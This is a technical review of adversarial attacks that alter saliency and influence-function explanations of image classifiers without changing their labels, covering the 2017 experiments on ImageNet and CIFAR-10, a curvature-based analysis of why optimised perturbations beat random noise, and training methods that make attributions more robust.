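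An attacker may be able to change integrated-gradients maps without the extra computation needed to attack them directly. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations against the simple gradient only, then looked at the integrated-gradients maps of the same altered images. On 200 ImageNet images, the perturbations changed those maps too, and by more than they changed maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. This test used the targeted method of Dombrowski and colleagues, so it does not establish how well the top-k or mass-centre attack would transfer.

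## What the attack did on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 2017 to 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked all three kinds of map directly, so their results do not depend on transfer from one kind to another. Their main test used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a pre-trained SqueezeNet, a network designed to match the accuracy of the older AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters. They drew 512 images at random from those that SqueezeNet classified correctly.

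They perturbed each image with the top-k attack, the mass-centre attack and, as a baseline, random sign noise, with per-pixel limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The noise moved every pixel up or down by the full limit, so no attack with the same limit could make a larger total change to the image. They compared the saliency maps before and after by top-1,000 intersection, Spearman's rho and centre-of-mass shift.

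Ghorbani and colleagues plotted nearly all the averages as curves and gave few exact numbers in the text. Their description makes the order of the curves clear, but not the size of most of the gaps between them.

### The two optimised attacks

Neither attack changed the network's label for any of the 512 images, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. Both attacks lowered the top-1,000 intersection and rho far more than noise did. The saliency maps already changed significantly at a budget of 2, a quarter of the largest tested.

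The attacks scored about the same on these two measures, even though they optimise different things. The mass-centre attack's objective does not include a list of top pixels. But to move the centre far, the attack has to take importance away from the places that held most of it, which probably also pushes many of the original top pixels down the ranking.

The centre-of-mass shift did separate the two. The mass-centre attack produced the largest average shift, as expected, since it maximises that shift, but it also changed the maps most visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of their three measures, the centre shift agreed best with their impression of how much a map had changed. They give no figure for that agreement, so it is a judgement from looking at examples, much like Chen and colleagues' later preference for Kendall's tau.

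The published paper opens with pictures of llamas and a monarch butterfly under the mass-centre attack at a budget of 8. After the attack, the saliency maps highlight parts of the picture that a person would not consider important. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) used the butterfly to argue that saliency maps are not a robust way to interpret networks. They describe the network as now recognising the butterfly by some green leaves in the background instead of its wings.

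The second map is for the altered image, so it isn't evidence that the leaves mattered to the network's decision on the original. Ghorbani and colleagues think each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the saliency method is broken.

### Integrated gradients held out best

Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods on all three measures. Two of its features could contribute to this. First, it multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which a perturbation of at most 8 hardly changes when the pixel is far from its baseline. DeepLIFT has the same factor but was less robust, so this factor cannot be the whole reason. Second, integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, and a perturbation moves most of that path less than it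 moves the image.

Integrated-gradients maps may also have changed less because the search through a smoothed network and 100 path points worked less well. Noise could help settle this because it involves no search. If these maps also changed less under noise, the advantage would lie in the maps themselves. The text gives only one upper limit for noise, covering all three methods, so it can't show whether they did.

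### Random noise

At a budget of 8, random signs alone, which were not chosen to change the ranking, pushed on average more than 70% of the top 1,000 pixels out of the top 1,000 for all three methods. A user would have taken those pixels as the most important.

At that budget, an optimised attack could therefore lower the top-1,000 intersection by at most a further 30 percentage points. Noise had already removed most of the intersection, so this measure cannot show a large gap between noise and attack. The smaller budgets and the other measures leave more room for a difference.

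Noise changed the maps much less by eye than by top-k intersection. Ghorbani and colleagues write that random signs did not substantially change the maps' global shape, although "local pockets of saliency" were sensitive. Both can be true, because if every score in a map moved one pixel to the right and no two top pixels were neighbours, the top-k intersection could fall to zero, yet the centre of mass would move by only one pixel and the heatmap would look almost the same. Noise on a real image is less orderly, but it could also replace most of the top pixels with others close by.

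The 2017 measures do not show how much of the loss was of this kind. The experiment establishes that noise at this budget makes the ranking of individual pixels in SqueezeNet's maps unreliable, but it does not show that the highlighted regions are unreliable too. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar distinction in their discussion, where they express most concern about settings in which people interpret individual features or small groups of them.

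### CIFAR-10

For the small images of CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues trained their own network, with six convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 units. They tested 750 images with the same budgets and set $k$ to 100 in both the top-k attack and the intersection.

The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same order as on ImageNet. The two attacks did about equally well on top-100 intersection and rho, and both beat noise. The mass-centre attack moved the centre furthest, and integrated gradients was again the most robust method. But the maps were harder to disrupt than those for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their theory that inputs with more dimensions are more fragile. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many.

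The comparison is weak evidence for that theory, because the number of dimensions was not the only thing that differed:

- The networks had different designs and different training data.
- The chance level of the intersection is about five times as high on CIFAR-10.
- A centre of mass has less room to move in a small image. The charts of centre shift run up to 80 pixels for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-10, or about 36% and 19% of the image width. These are the ends of the axes and not results, but they suggest that the CIFAR-10 maps moved less even in proportion to their size.

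A cleaner test would train one network architecture on the same photographs at several resolutions and keep $k$ at a fixed share of the pixels.

The CIFAR-10 network was also a weak classifier, with a test accuracy of 73%. Chang and Lipson reproduce a table of 30 models with accuracies from 82.0% to 97.1% on the same test set, including standard residual networks at about 93%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore come from a network that few people would have used in practice, and it is not obvious whether a better network would have had more or less stable maps.

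Ghorbani and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to examine how a map can change so much while the label stays the same. For 1,000 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the class score fastest and the direction that changes the simple gradient fastest. For this test they replaced the ReLUs with softplus and retrained the network, whose accuracy stayed at 73%. The two directions were generally at right angles, so an attacker can move the image in the direction that disturbs the map with little effect on the prediction.

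In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly always within about three degrees of a right angle, so the right angle here is less remarkable than it sounds. It is best read as a sign that the two directions are not strongly linked, which is all the attacker needs.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and influence functions

All three main methods depend on gradients or something close to them. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the attack on deep Taylor decomposition, which is not directly based on gradients. It passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each neuron. They report that the attack succeeded on this fourth method, but they used only 100 ImageNet images, a fifth as many as in the main tests, and the published version of the paper leaves the test out.

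In a separate experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a given training image had counted for more during training. They retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, a larger network, to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 photographs. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images. They then perturbed 200 test images in a single step designed to lower the influence of the three most influential training images.

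At a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one example from Ghorbani and colleagues, the correlation was −0.98, so the training images that had most supported the prediction now counted most against it.

Noise had little effect by comparison. Random signs with a budget of about 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8 and generally left the most influential images in place. Noise therefore does not disrupt every kind of explanation the way it disrupted the top pixels of saliency maps, though the two results are hard to compare exactly because the networks and the numbers of ranked items differ.

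### From the preprint to the published paper

Ghorbani and colleagues posted the first version of the paper as a preprint in October 2017 and presented a short version at a NIPS workshop that year. They revised it in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. They kept the main experiment but shifted the emphasis from fragility in general to deliberate attacks.

| Part of the paper | Workshop version, 2017 | AAAI version, 2019 |
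|---|---|---|
| Abstract, on the maps | "extremely fragile" | Attackers can produce very different maps for near-identical images |
| Abstract, on noise | Even small random perturbations can affect the maps | No mention |
| Opening figure | Maps of the altered images are "meaningless" | Maps shift to features that people would not find salient |
| Caption to the main results | Noise already causes significant changes | The two attacks are far more effective than noise |

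The published abstract, in which Ghorbani and colleagues write of small systematic perturbations, fits the evidence better. The maps kept their general shape under noise, so "extremely fragile" described the pixel ranking fairly but overstated the fragility of the map as a whole. "Meaningless" was also hard to reconcile with the workshop paper's own conclusion, which states that the paper does not suggest interpretations are meaningless.

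The AAAI version keeps the finding that noise displaced most of the top pixels, including the figure of less than 30%, and its discussion still warns that importance scores can be sensitive even to random perturbation. But it has no appendices, so it omits the remark that noise left the global shape of the maps largely intact, which had appeared in an appendix under the chart of centre shifts.

### One small network

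The 512 ImageNet images were enough to estimate the average intersection fairly precisely. An intersection lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average is at most about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. But all 512 maps came from one small network, so the experiment could not show how much the results vary from one network to another.

Later work fills part of this gap. Wang and colleagues ran the top-k attack on ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a deeper and much more widely used network, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) attacked maps from several ImageNet networks with a method modelled on the 2017 attack. It added a penalty during the search to keep the predicted class ahead of the runner-up class, and it computed every reported figure on the original network, not on a smoothed substitute. It measured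 sensitivity and stability, so its results cannot be compared with the top-1,000 intersections from SqueezeNet.

The restriction to correctly classified images has lasted longer. Chen and colleagues also adopted it when they measured how well their trained networks resisted the attack. It keeps the experiment simple, but it excludes the images for which users may need a map most, since people often consult saliency maps to find out why a network made a mistake. Results might well differ on misclassified images, because a network is often less confident when it is wrong, and an attacker can't change an image near the boundary between two classes as much before its label changes.

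## Why an optimised perturbation moves a map further than random noise

The random noise in the 2017 experiments changed every pixel by the full budget, with a random sign. The attacks still changed the maps much more, because they chose each pixel's sign so that the effects added up instead of cancelling. Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian to explain the size of this difference, and their argument applies most directly to the simple gradient.

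### How the gradient responds to a small change

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient of the class score changes by about the Hessian times the perturbation:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta .$$

To first order, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient at pixel $i$ by $\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the score and the sum runs over every pixel in the image. An optimised perturbation can give all the terms the same sign, so $n$ terms of equal size add up to $n$ times one term. With random noise, the signs are random and the sum is typically only about $\sqrt n$ times one term. The gap between the two can therefore grow with the number of pixels.

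A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same for every image and no perturbation can change its map. An attack on a simple-gradient map can work only if the network has some curvature.

The size of the Hessian alone does not tell how much a map can change. Doubling the class score doubles both the gradient and the Hessian but leaves the normalised map as it was. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide one by the other. Their normalised curvature is

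$$\frac{\|H\|_2}{\|\nabla f\|_2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the most that $H$ can stretch a vector of length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They define it for the training loss $f$, but the ratio makes equal sense for a class score. Multiplied by the length of the perturbation, it gives the largest first-order change in the gradient as a fraction of the gradient's own length.

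### One unit: the gradient changes but the ranking does not

Ghorbani and colleagues start with a single unit, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $g$ is a curved function. Its gradient is $w\,g'(w\cdot x)$ and its Hessian is $g''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$, so the relative change in the gradient at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i}=\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta .$$

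The attacker changes the unit's input most with $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training keeps the Euclidean length of $w$ about the same however many inputs there are. With 150,528 equal weights and a length of 1, the sum of the absolute weights is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388. Noise that perturbs each input by $\epsilon$ with a random sign moves the unit's input by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, whatever the number of inputs. The attacker's perturbation moves the unit's input 388 times as far as this noise typically does.

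This gain depends on how many inputs the unit has, not on the size of the image. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Ghorbani and colleagues trained, each unit receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. An aligned perturbation moves such a unit at most 5.2 times as far as noise does. Units in later layers receive input from larger areas, so their gain can be greater.

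A more serious limit of the one-unit model is that the perturbation does not change the feature ranking. The right-hand side of the formula does not contain $i$, so the gradient at every pixel is multiplied by the same factor. The normalised score of pixel $i$ is $|w_i|/\|w\|_1$ before and after, so the top-k intersection stays at 100% and the centre of mass does not move. Ghorbani and colleagues present this as the simplest model that an attack on a map can affect, but they normalise their maps so that a change of this kind does not count. The model shows how an aligned perturbation has a larger effect when there are many inputs, but a network needs at least two units with weights in different directions for the ranking to change.

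### Two units that trade places

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two softplus units (with $\beta=1$). Unit A reads the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and unit B reads the right half. Each unit has 75,264 equal positive weights of about 0.0036, which form a weight vector of length 1. For the original image, the input to A's softplus is 2 and the input to B's is 0. The slope is therefore 0.88 for A and 0.5 for B, so every pixel on the left ranks above every pixel on the right.

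The attacker now darkens every pixel on the left and brightens every pixel on the right by 1.86 on the scale of 0 to 255, or 0.0073 on a scale of 0 to 1. This change moves each unit's input by 2 when multiplied by the weight and added up over 75,264 pixels.

| Image | Input of A | Input of B | Class score | Left half's share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2.82 | 64% |
| Half the perturbation | 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 50% |
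| Full perturbation | 0 | 2 | 2.82 | 36% |
| Random signs of the same size | 2 ± 0.007 | 0 ± 0.007 | about 2.82 | 64% |

The score returns exactly to its starting value, but the two halves have swapped places in the ranking and the centre of mass has moved about 31 pixels. Even a budget of 1 would reverse the order, because it would change the inputs to 0.92 and 1.08.

Random-sign noise of the same size as the attack moves each unit's input by only about 0.007, because nearly all of the 75,264 small effects cancel. It changes the gradient by about 0.2% of its length, compared with 53% for the attack. To move a unit's input by 1, the noise would typically have to change every pixel by the whole brightness scale.

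The attacker must also choose the right sign for the perturbation. Brightening the left and darkening the right takes the inputs to 4 and −2. To first order, this moves the gradient as far as the perturbation in the table does, but it raises the left half's share to 89% and leaves the order unchanged. The length of $H\delta$ measures how far the gradient moves, not how many pixels change rank.

### The advantage over noise in general

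For a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$, the largest possible first-order change in the gradient is $|\lambda_{\max}|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the eigenvalue of the Hessian with the largest magnitude. Wang and colleagues use this limit as the basis for a training method. The effect of random signs follows from the fact that the signs of different pixels are independent, so that on average the cross terms cancel:

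$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2=\epsilon^2\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2=\epsilon^2\|H\|_F^2 .$$

Here $\|H\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, whose square is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Random signs have a length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in an image of $d$ values, and no perturbation within the budget is longer. The largest possible change, divided by the typical change under noise, is therefore at most

$$\frac{|\lambda_{\max}|\,\epsilon\sqrt d}{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{r}},\qquad r=\frac{\|H\|_F^2}{\lambda_{\max}^2}.$$

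The quantity $r$ is the Hessian's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the class score is strongly curved. It is 1 if only one direction is curved, and $d$ if all are curved equally. When $r = d$, the attacker has no advantage over random noise, because perturbations of the same size change the gradient by the same amount in every direction.

If the Hessian of an image with 150,528 values has an effective rank of 100, the attacker's advantage over random noise is at most $\sqrt{1505}$, or about 39. For a CIFAR-10 image with the same effective rank, the limit is 5.5. This would support Ghorbani and colleagues' view that larger inputs are more fragile. But if the effective rank grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the limit would be the same for both images.

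In the two-unit example, the effective rank is 1.18, which gives a limit of 358, but the actual advantage is 274. To reach 358, the attacker would have to put the perturbation's whole length into the right half, where unit B is more strongly curved, and the per-pixel budget does not allow that.

Measuring $r$ requires only Hessian-vector products, not the full Hessian. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) estimates the Frobenius norm by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the products. A few more products give the largest eigenvalue. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) uses a similar measure, called "stable rank", because it can be computed from such products alone.

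A similar law holds for attacks on labels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, if the boundary between the classes is nearly flat, noise that changes the label must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so. They also considered an attacker confined to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, who needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest. With 1% of the dimensions, that factor is only ten, so an attacker can do much better than noise without full control of the image.

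The result for labels requires low curvature, while an attack on a map requires some curvature. When the decision boundary is nearly flat, the label also depends mainly on movement perpendicular to it, whereas a map can respond to movement in many directions. Random noise should therefore disturb maps at lower levels than it disturbs labels, and it did in an experiment from *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the brightness range lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only mildly, but it significantly lowered the correlation between the maps before and after the noise was added.

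The formula may also help explain why integrated gradients resisted the attack best. For these maps, the matrix that multiplies $\delta$ is the two-part derivative from the section on the attack. The part from the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is diagonal, so each pixel affects only its own score. A purely diagonal matrix turns every pattern of signs into a change of the same length, which leaves the attacker no advantage in length over noise. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, computed the matrix for CIFAR-10 and two collections of small grey images and found that its diagonal dominated. The other part, which comes from the path, may be larger than it appears, since using too few path points can miss some of the curvature. The attacker can also still choose which pixels go up and which go down.

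### Measured curvature

The size of the advantage on a real network depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the pixels for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged them over 100 test images, and found only a few large ones. Such a spectrum has a low effective rank, which favours the attacker.

But they used the Hessian of the loss, and the softmax alone could produce such a spectrum. Wang and colleagues give a formula for a ReLU network,

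$$H_{\text{loss}}\approx W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ holds the probabilities. With ten classes this matrix has a rank of at most nine, however many pixels the image has. If only two classes have any real probability, the rank is one, and the loss is a curved function of the difference between two scores. Where those scores are locally linear, this is the one-unit model again, so the curvature rescales the gradient without reordering it. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked maps of the pre-softmax score, for which this part of the curvature does not exist.

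The boundary between two classes gives better evidence, because its shape is the same whether one computes it from scores or probabilities. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured its curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions, and the few curved directions were largely the same for different images. They computed 200 shared directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading ones near images they had not used to compute them.

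They then found that perturbations designed to change the label had 0.64 of their length within those 200 curved directions for one network and 0.60 for the other, compared with 0.25 for random noise. In squared length, which adds up to 1 over all directions, the designed perturbations had about 40% in the curved directions and noise had 6%.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a method they argue corrects errors in earlier estimates of curvature. For each image, they searched for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was closest. At the boundary points of 50 CIFAR-10 images, curvature was notably larger within the spaces spanned by these directions than within random spaces. They leave networks with ReLUs and other non-smooth functions to future work.

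Both studies support the idea that a search finds curvature that noise mostly misses. However, they measured that curvature at the decision boundary, while a user computes the saliency map at the image itself. They also searched for directions that change the label. Neither study reports the effective rank of the class score's Hessian at an ordinary image, a value required by the formula.

Depth may make the curvature more uneven. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that in deep networks with random weights, some of the boundary's curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. If the other curvatures stay small, the effective rank falls and the attacker's advantage over random noise grows. Training may change this.

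Researchers have had less success predicting which individual images have unstable maps. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) compares the average change in the gradient under random perturbations with the spectral entropy of the network's first derivatives. Spectral entropy measures how evenly those derivatives spread over different directions. The correlation was weak on MNIST and CIFAR images, and on MNIST it varied between training runs. A measure based on second derivatives might predict instability better, since second derivatives determine how the gradient changes.

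### Why the label can stay the same

In the one-unit model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the score most. An attacker could not change such a gradient much without putting the label at risk. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this link weakens when there are more units. They take a network with one hidden layer,

$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{h}v_j\,g(w_j\cdot x),$$

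and assume that the weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular to each other. Then

$$\nabla S=\sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j,\qquad H=\sum_j v_j\,g''(w_j\cdot x)\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

The gradient changes most along the weight vector of the unit with the largest $|v_j g''|\,\|w_j\|^2$, while the score rises fastest along a mixture of all the weight vectors. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is $1/\sqrt h$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units and 84 degrees for 100.

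Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the gradient and the most fragile direction are not parallel unless $g'=g''$. This exception is a mistake, because even when $g'=g''$ the gradient is a mixture of weight vectors, while the most fragile direction is a single weight vector. The two are parallel only if one unit supplies the whole gradient.

The derivation fits the right angles found in the CIFAR-10 test, but chance alone would also produce them, so the test cannot confirm this explanation.

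Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a much closer link. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cosine between the gradient of the loss and the direction of its greatest curvature averaged 0.43, an angle of about 65 degrees, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The average rose to 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial images. The softmax is again a likely reason for the difference from the 2017 test. When two classes compete, the gradient of the loss and the direction of its greatest curvature both point along the difference between the gradients of the two class scores. It would then be harder for an attacker to disturb the gradient of the loss without affecting the prediction than to do the same with the gradient of a class score.

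Even a close link would not necessarily protect the map. Wang and Kong note that if a perturbation $\delta$ lets a rival class overtake the predicted one, then to first order $-\delta$ increases the predicted class's lead. Both perturbations change the gradient by vectors of the same length. Requiring the predicted label to stay the same therefore does not lower the largest possible gradient change if only one rival is close. With several close rivals, $\delta$ might let one overtake the predicted class and $-\delta$ might let another do so. The two-unit example shows a further difficulty for the attacker, because the ranking may reverse under only one of $\delta$ and $-\delta$.

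The attacker can also keep the score constant. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As an image moves along this surface, its gradient changes direction only where the surface bends. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. Staying on the surface rules out only one direction of movement at each point, so in an image with thousands of values, the attacker has almost as much freedom as before.

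### Where the first-order rule fails

For a ReLU network, whose Hessian is zero at almost every image, the rule wrongly predicts that neither an attack nor noise will change the gradient. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* uses an exact version, which adds up the Hessian along a path from the original image to the altered one. For a straight path it is

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt .$$

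In a ReLU network, the integral jumps each time the path crosses a kink. With a single hidden layer, switching unit $j$ on adds $v_jw_j$ to the gradient, and switching it off subtracts the same term.

The two-unit example still works with this version if ReLUs replace the softplus units. When their inputs are 1 and −1, all the importance is on the left and the score is 1. The same perturbation of 1.86 per pixel changes the inputs to −1 and 1, which moves all the importance to the right and returns the score to 1. A perturbation of that size with random signs leaves the map unchanged, because it moves an input by only 0.007, which is too little to reach the ReLU's kink at zero.

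A real network has many units, and some of them are close to a kink. Suppose a layer has 100,000 units whose weights have a length of 1 and whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Random signs with a budget of 8 move each unit's input by about 0.03, enough to switch about 1% of the units, or 1,000. Noise therefore changes the gradients of real networks more than the example suggests. Where many pixels have nearly equal scores, a small change can reshuffle the top $k$. The attacker can push chosen units over kinks that are much further away.

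Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handle kinks by comparing the gradients at two images a finite distance apart instead of computing the exact second derivative. This measures how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood, which is more relevant to an attack with a fixed budget, but the result depends on the chosen distance.

Large budgets make the rule inaccurate for smooth networks too. In the softplus example, the rule predicts that a perturbation of 1.86 per pixel will change the slopes of A and B from 0.88 and 0.5 to 0.67 and 1.0. The slopes actually become 0.5 and 0.88, so the predicted order is right but the sizes are wrong. With a budget of 8, the rule predicts a slope of 2.65 for B, although the slope of a softplus never exceeds 1.

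The slopes level off at 0 and 1, so an attack 274 times as effective as noise to first order does not do 274 times as much damage at a large budget. A top-k intersection also cannot fall below zero, however far the gradient moves. The factor $\sqrt{d/r}$ roughly describes the attack's advantage over noise for small perturbations and how that advantage depends on dimension, but it does not predict the gaps between the measured curves.

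Wang and Kong measured the error of the linear approximation for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 as between 0.07 and 0.09, which they call negligible beside an average map length of 3.47. A fairer comparison is with how far an attack moves the map. When they attacked six robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 25.5, the integrated gradients maps moved by 0.20 to 0.41 on average. An error of 0.08 would be a substantial part of such a change, though the two sets of figures may come from different networks and budgets.

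## Training networks and smoothing maps to withstand the attack, from 2019

If curvature makes a network's maps fragile, training the network to have less of it should make them more stable. Researchers tried several ways of doing this from 2019. To test whether the training had worked, Chen and colleagues ran the top-k attack of 2017 on each trained network's integrated-gradients maps and reported top-k intersection and Kendall's tau. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) used the same budgets, step sizes and values of k so that their results could be compared with the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues used the attack with their own settings.

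### Robust Attribution Regularization

Ordinary training lowers a loss $\ell$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Chen and colleagues add a penalty on attributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the integrated gradient of the loss, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and the altered image $x'$ as the input. It assigns each pixel a share of the change in the loss between the two images. The function $s$ turns these shares into one number.

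Each training step first searches within the budget for an $x'$ that makes the penalty large, using signed steps much like those of the 2017 attack. It then holds $x'$ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the objective. The search took 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for traffic signs and flowers.

The choice of $s$ matters a great deal. If $s$ is the plain sum, completeness gives $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the objective becomes

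$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x').$$

Ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed to cause the largest loss, already controls attributions to some extent, but only weakly, because positive and negative scores cancel. If a perturbation raises the loss by 5 through one pixel and lowers it by 5 through another, their scores sum to zero.

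Absolute values prevent this. Chen and colleagues tested two losses that use them:

$$\text{IG-NORM:}\quad \ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1$$

$$\text{IG-SUM-NORM:}\quad \max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\big\}$$

IG-SUM-NORM is adversarial training with an extra term for the size of the attributions, weighted by $\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, summing the attributions and summing their absolute values lead to the same training objective. This result has little bearing on rankings, because no perturbation can reorder the simple-gradient map of such a network.

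The penalty also differs from the change a user would see in the map. Take the function $x_1x_2$ and move the input from (1, 1) to (1, 2). With a baseline of zero, the map goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), so both scores rise by 0.5. But the penalty uses the integrated gradient from the first input to the second, which is (0, 1) because $x_1$ did not move. This integrated gradient and the change in the map agree only in their sum, although Sarkar and colleagues, who use a similar penalty, write them as equal.

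### Results on four image collections

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of training. They measured intersections over the top 100 pixels, or the top 1,000 for flowers, and "label attack" means accuracy on images perturbed to change the label.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Top-k intersection | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
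| | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Clothing | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
| | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% | 0.68 |
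| | Adversarial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% | 0.75 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.12% | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.87% | 0.78 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.68% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.33% | 0.80 |

The flower images have 16,384 pixels (128 by 128), so if whole pixels were ranked, two unrelated maps would share 6.1% of their top 1,000 by chance. The ordinary network's 8.12% is barely above that. If the three colour values of each pixel were ranked separately, the chance level would be 2.0%, and 8.12% would be about four times chance. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they ranked pixels or colour values. The difference is small for the trained networks, where 66.33% becomes 0.64 for pixels or 0.66 for colour values after correction for chance.

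Adversarial training alone accounted for 48 of the 58 percentage points that separate the ordinary network from IG-SUM-NORM on flowers, but only 7 of 33 on clothing. IG-NORM has a slightly lower tau than adversarial training on both datasets, although Chen and colleagues describe their models as consistently better than adversarial training on attribution.

IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points. The drop on the flower dataset was 4.4 points, which is only six of its 136 test images. The standard error of an average intersection over the correctly classified flowers could be as high as 4.7 points, so gaps of two or three points between defences on this dataset are weak evidence that one works better.

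The benefit mostly carried over to simple-gradient maps. On flowers, the intersection rose from 6.7% with ordinary training to 54.1% with adversarial training and 65.6% with IG-SUM-NORM. On clothing, adversarial training did slightly better than IG-SUM-NORM (58.4% versus 54.9%).

Individual images can show larger differences than these averages. In Chen and colleagues' opening example, the intersection for a windflower is 0.1% with ordinary training and 60.1% with IG-SUM-NORM. *Framework for Attributional Robustness* (Ivankay et al., 2020) shows a photograph whose top-300 intersection was 12% for an ordinary network and 93% for one trained with the paper's method.

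### A penalty that training hardly lowered

Chen and colleagues admit that they did not optimise the attribution term well. When they stopped training IG-NORM on digits, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. They name unstable second derivatives and an unsuitable network architecture as possible causes.

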